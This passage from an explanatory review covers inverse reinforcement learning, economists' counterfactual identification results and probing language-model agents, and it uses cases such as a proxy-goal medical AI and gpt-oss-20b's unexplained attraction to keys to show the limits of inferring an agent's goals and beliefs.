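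The AI may also have learned a proxy for its intended goal. Suppose it pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the hospital's test at least 90% of the time when the test says a patient is well. The smallest gaps are then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. Full agreement in those cases would raise them only to −0.6 and −0.8, because the AI might still count some patients as healthy when the test says they are ill. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the test, both fall to −1.

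### Predictions that hold under every explanation

Economists have a more encouraging result. Many reward functions can fit the same record of choices, and *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) works out which predictions they all share. These reward functions all predict the same new behaviour if an option disappears, or if rewards change by amounts that the researcher can state in advance, such as a fixed subsidy. Their predictions generally differ if the transition model changes, or if the reward for one option changes by a percentage.

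The two robots from the last section illustrate the difference. They behave identically at γ = 0.9, but one doesn't care about the charging bay, and the other has the shaped rewards (900 for entering, −100 for each further step there and −1,000 for leaving). The table shows what each would gain by entering the bay and leaving at once.

| Change | Robot that doesn't care | Robot with bay rewards |
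|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0 |
| Leaving earns an extra 100 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 900 − 0.9 × 900 = 90 |
| Staying in the bay becomes impossible | 0 | 0 |
| Any penalty for leaving is halved | 0 | 900 − 0.9 × 500 = 450 |

An observer who can't tell the robots apart can still predict how they will respond to the bonus or the ban on staying. But the observer can't predict how a given robot will respond if the penalty for leaving is halved, because only the second robot then enters the bay.

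van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the observer can even make some predictions with a reward function that is almost certainly wrong. They use the log-policy reward from the last section, r(s, a) = ln π(a | s). If the transition model and discount factor stay the same, this function gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. It also predicts what the agent will do when some options disappear.

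Suppose the worker goes to the café on 60% of mornings, uses the machine on 30% and makes tea on 10%. If the machine breaks, the log rewards predict that the worker will go to the café 0.6 / 0.7 = 86% of the time, and so does every other reward function that fits these frequencies under softmax choice. This prediction depends on the softmax formula. If the worker used the machine on days when they didn't feel like walking, they will probably switch to tea on those days, and 86% will be too high.

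Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested the distinction on American farmland, where owners decide whether to plant crops and pay a cost for changing the use of a field. An earlier study had set some of these costs to zero in order to estimate the rest. Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested that assumption using land prices, which reflect what owners expect a field to earn, and rejected it. The old model and the corrected one still predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But their predictions differed for a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a tax on fertiliser, sometimes even in the direction of the response.

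Rust's study of bus engines has the same weakness. The data alone can't show how Harold Zurcher would respond if replacing an engine cost 10% more. Rust could predict his response only by assuming that the replacement cost doesn't depend on the bus's mileage and that a bus with no mileage costs nothing to run.

Many policies combine changes of both sorts. The Danish study that Rawat and Rust describe predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut pollution. The researchers could state the tax changes in advance, but the price of used cars would also change, and how much depends on the preferences they had inferred. Predicting who would be better off is harder still, because a correct prediction of behaviour isn't enough to measure welfare, as Kalouptsidi and colleagues show. When the data are consistent with more than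 one answer, economists can compute a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues do this for both behaviour and welfare in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*.

The economists' results are compatible with those of Bellot and colleagues because in both, a prediction is safe only if every explanation that fits the record implies it. A known bonus or a missing option doesn't change the results of the other actions, so whatever the observer doesn't know cancels out. If the hospital runs out of treatment B, for example, the observer can predict which of the remaining treatments a grounded AI will choose, since it knows how well each one works. But the second drug changes what the treatments do for 60% of patients, so the AI's choice depends on beliefs that were never tested in training.

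The economists don't know the agent's reward function but assume that the agent knows the new transition model, while Bellot and colleagues know the AI's goal but not what it expects in the new environment. An observer who knows neither the agent's goal nor its expectations can predict less than either result suggests.

### Language models as observers

*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict the effects of interventions in Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations have hidden traits such as aggression. Eleven models read reports of past play, forecast what would happen next and ranked the civilisations by their hidden traits. They also predicted the effect of editing a saved game, for example by enlarging a civilisation's treasury or changing its personality. Li and colleagues then ran the game with and without each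 edit to find its true effect.

Models that were good at inferring traits or edits were not reliably good at forecasting. On a scale where a perfect prediction of an edit's effect scores 1 and a prediction of no effect scores 0, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 in the main setting. Most predicted the direction of the effect better than chance but got its size badly wrong. They overreacted, changing their forecasts as much after a meaningless edit as after a real one. Randomness in the game limits an ideal observer to about 0.39, but it can't explain a negative score. A model that also had a manual of the game's rules and other tools scored 0.13.

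### Recovering an agent's model of the world

IRL infers an agent's goal from its policy and a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) instead infers the agent's model of the world from its policy and known goals. The method needs an agent that can pursue many different goals on request.

Suppose an observer tells the delivery robot to cross the mud 100 times, but first lets it choose whether to aim to get stuck at most k times or more than k times. If the robot expects to get stuck on one crossing in five, it will choose "more than k" when k is well below 20 and "at most k" when k is well above 20. The observer can infer the robot's belief by varying k and finding where its choice switches.

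Longer tasks give better estimates. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a goal made of n smaller goals in sequence, so making the sequence four times as long halves the error. This holds even for agents that usually fail. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state or that act partly at random, although the randomness makes the estimates poorer.

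These methods can't recover a goal and a world model together, for the reasons given in the last section. They also assume that the observer knows which part of the world is the agent. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) made an early attempt to drop that assumption. Its program learned to imitate an agent on a small grid while ignoring a decoy that moved at random.

### A language model that likes keys

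*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, found its way across grids drawn in text. In one grid, the model had to fetch a key to open a door that blocked the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. An observer would naturally conclude that it wanted the key only to get through the door.

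Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key 67% of the time. They suggest the model may have learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. In the grid with the door, the model had to fetch the key anyway, so its behaviour there could not reveal this attraction.

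Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, applied IRL to the same model on a small grid with 39 open cells, a key and a door. They used the model's moves and features taken from its internal activity to estimate how much it valued each state, then predicted its moves in other cases. The inferred values predicted only 29% of moves when the model had to answer at once and 45% when it could reason first. Guessing among the four directions would get 25%.

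### What access to the inside could add

Both models of the medical AI fit its behaviour, but they give different predictions for patients on the second drug. If a researcher could read those predictions inside the AI, they would have evidence favouring one model over the other.

Some trained agents store useful numbers that their behaviour doesn't reveal. Consider an agent that learned a Q-value for each of many known goals g. By definition,

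Q_g(s, a) = r_g(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) V_g(s′).

A researcher who can read the Q-values knows everything here except p̂, the agent's internal model. Each goal gives one equation, and the probabilities for a given action must add up to 1, so in a yard with 10 states, nine sufficiently different goals would determine them all. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which the model can be recovered this way and presents evidence that better-performing agents contain more accurate models. It doesn't cover agents that can't see the whole state or that don't learn Q-values.

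To infer a language model's beliefs, researchers usually train a probe, a small program that predicts a fact from the model's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct a map of the grid at each step, then checked the model's moves against it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have been sensible given a false picture of where it was.

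But the 58% is not strong evidence, because a blurred map will make some mistakes look sensible by accident. Across all moves, the model's behaviour fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one (87% against 83%), so an observer who assumed that the model saw the grid correctly would have predicted its moves better. The reconstructed grid fitted better than the real one when Arghal and colleagues allowed several likely positions for the model and its goal, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as right.

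Okcu and colleagues used probes to measure the belief–action gap, which is how much value a move loses compared with the best move given what the model seems to believe. The average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, so the model's moves fitted its apparent beliefs and values better. There was no sign that the model understood the grid better, and the probes' estimate of its location became less precise. Some of the improvement may come from the method, because they estimated the model's values separately before and after reasoning, and the later estimates predicted its moves better.

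Asking the model what it believes is not always enough to predict what it will do, either. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly said that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

A probe may also detect a fact that plays little part in the model's decision. Okcu and colleagues found internal activity that showed how settled the model's choice was, but changing that activity to favour a particular move worked only 3.6% of the time, no better than a random change of the same size. By contrast, adding a sentence to the model's written reasoning in favour of its second choice usually changed its preferred move. They note that other ways of editing the activity might work better.

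Probes are also least reliable in the cases where an observer most needs them, because researchers have to train them on cases whose answers they already know. On states left out of the training data, Okcu and colleagues' probe found the model's exact location 35% of the time before the model reasoned and 13% afterwards. A researcher who wanted to know what the medical AI expects for patients on the second drug would have to trust a probe trained on patients who had never taken that drug.
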